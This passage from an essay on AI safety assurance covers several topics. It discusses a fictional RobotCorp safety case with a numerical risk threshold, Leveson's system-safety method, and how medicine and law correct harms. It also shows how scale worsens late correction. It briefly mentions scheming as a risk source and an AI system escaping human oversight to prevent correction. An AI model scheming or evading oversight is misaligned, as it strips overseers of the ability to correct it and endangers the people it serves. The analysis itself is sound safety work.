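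A numerical threshold makes the claim clearer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a trial safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker that wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write product code. The case would have to show that the chance of the coding agent causing unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products. The case allots half of the permitted risk to human malice, a quarter to mistakes and a quarter to scheming.

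Readers can understand this claim and decide whether they accept it, but the number is hard to justify. The safety case itself lists the lack of any derivation for it as an open objection, and much of the evidence is still to be gathered. Testing alone could hardly justify the number, because RobotCorp would need about 30,000 independent three-month trials without unacceptable harm to be 95 per cent confident of such a low risk. A limit that suits one company also may not suit a whole industry. If 100 companies each ran exactly this risk independently, the chance of at least one such harm within a year would be about 4 per cent.

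Safety engineers leave their definition of harm open. *Definitions*, a chapter on the field's vocabulary, lists injuries, deaths, and damage to property and the environment, then adds any other loss that regulators or stakeholders consider harmful. That last clause would be useless in a proof, but in a safety case it lets someone raise a harm the engineers overlooked. It also means that the case is never final.

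### Treating safety as a property of the whole system

The engineer Nancy Leveson would object to stating safety as a property of a model. *System safety engineering* (2014), a discussion of her book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her view that "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Accidents often come from interactions between parts, even when no single part has failed.

Her accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Regulators, managers, operators and software each impose constraints on the level below and receive information back, and an accident happens when they fail to enforce a constraint. Analysts use the corresponding method, STPA, to look for control actions that could lead to a hazard. For the medical assistant, a hazard might be that a patient takes a dose nobody has checked against her other medicines. An analyst would then ask how this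 could happen. For example, the assistant might confirm a dose without seeing the patient's prescriptions while the pharmacist assumes that it has seen them, so the patient could get hurt even if neither malfunctions.

This method does not require estimating how likely each failure is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which recommends the method for AI, reports Leveson's view that such probabilities are unknowable. If she is right, no one could establish RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000.

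In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the system view to AI, comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safety measures still make sense at the level of the model. The two positions are compatible. Developers cannot express "no patient will come to harm" as a property of the model alone, but they can state what the model will do if its surroundings meet certain conditions, for example that it never confirms a dose unless it has the patient's full list of medicines. The hospital must then ensure that the list is correct. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers supply such conditions with their models, as makers of railway and car components already do.

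Evidence that Leveson's method works for AI is still limited. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) found it useful for a very simple control system, but did not compare it with other approaches. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that a deployed model works alongside input filters, output monitors, identity checks and other processes, and that studying each one separately may miss behaviour caused by their interactions. It proposes using the analysis to build safety cases. But a wider system has more parts to model, including people whose habits change. Leveson's method can produce better constraints, but it doesn't show that the wider system has laws that could be used to prove those constraints sufficient.

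### How medicine and law manage

Doctors and courts show that a society can often keep harm and deceit at a tolerable level without exact scientific laws or proofs. But they don't guarantee that harm or deceit won't happen, so AI developers who want a guarantee can't rely on their example.

Medicine relies partly on prevention. *Safety III* points out that hospitals introduce infection control and protocols for giving medicines before a crisis occurs, even though they use few formal methods to design them. Courts use precedent to clarify the boundary of fraud without a complete definition. Once a court decides whether a particular half-truth was fraud, later courts can compare new cases with that one. Medicine and the courts also correct mistakes afterwards. For example, regulators approved the painkiller rofecoxib in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it increased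 the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Such corrections depend on people being able to object. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that formal methods alone cannot remove the vagueness of "safe", and that developers need channels through which the people affected can challenge a system's specification. Medicine and law have long had such channels in complaints, appeals and lawsuits. They have also had time to use them, because human bodies and motives change little from decade to decade. What doctors learned about a drug twenty years ago, for example, usually still applies.

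AI systems partly fit this pattern. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a finding about one copy is evidence about all of them. A developer can also correct every copy with one update, whereas nobody can correct all doctors overnight. But small changes in wording can alter a model's answers considerably, so a model may respond differently to two cases that a court would consider alike. A finding may also stop applying when the developer releases the next version. In their review of DeepMind's case, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues observe that developers are actively working to improve some of the abilities that the case relies on models lacking.

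Scale also increases the harm from late correction. Suppose a false belief about a medicine matters in one in 10,000 consultations, and nobody notices it for 60 days. A doctor who holds the belief and sees 25 patients a day would probably misadvise nobody in that time. An assistant with a million conversations a day would misadvise about 6,000 people. A 60-day delay is plausible, since the false murder tip in Philadelphia went unreported to the police for more than two months.

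Developers and regulators could slow some of this down. In RobotCorp's case, any change to the model, the software around it or its permissions suspends the agent's right to add code to products until the company has tested the new version. A health service could similarly keep one version of an assistant for a year, introduce it to a few clinics first and pay someone to look for injuries. These measures would give precedent and correction time to work, though patients would wait longer for improvements. They would help much less if a system escaped human oversight, because it might then be able to prevent correction.
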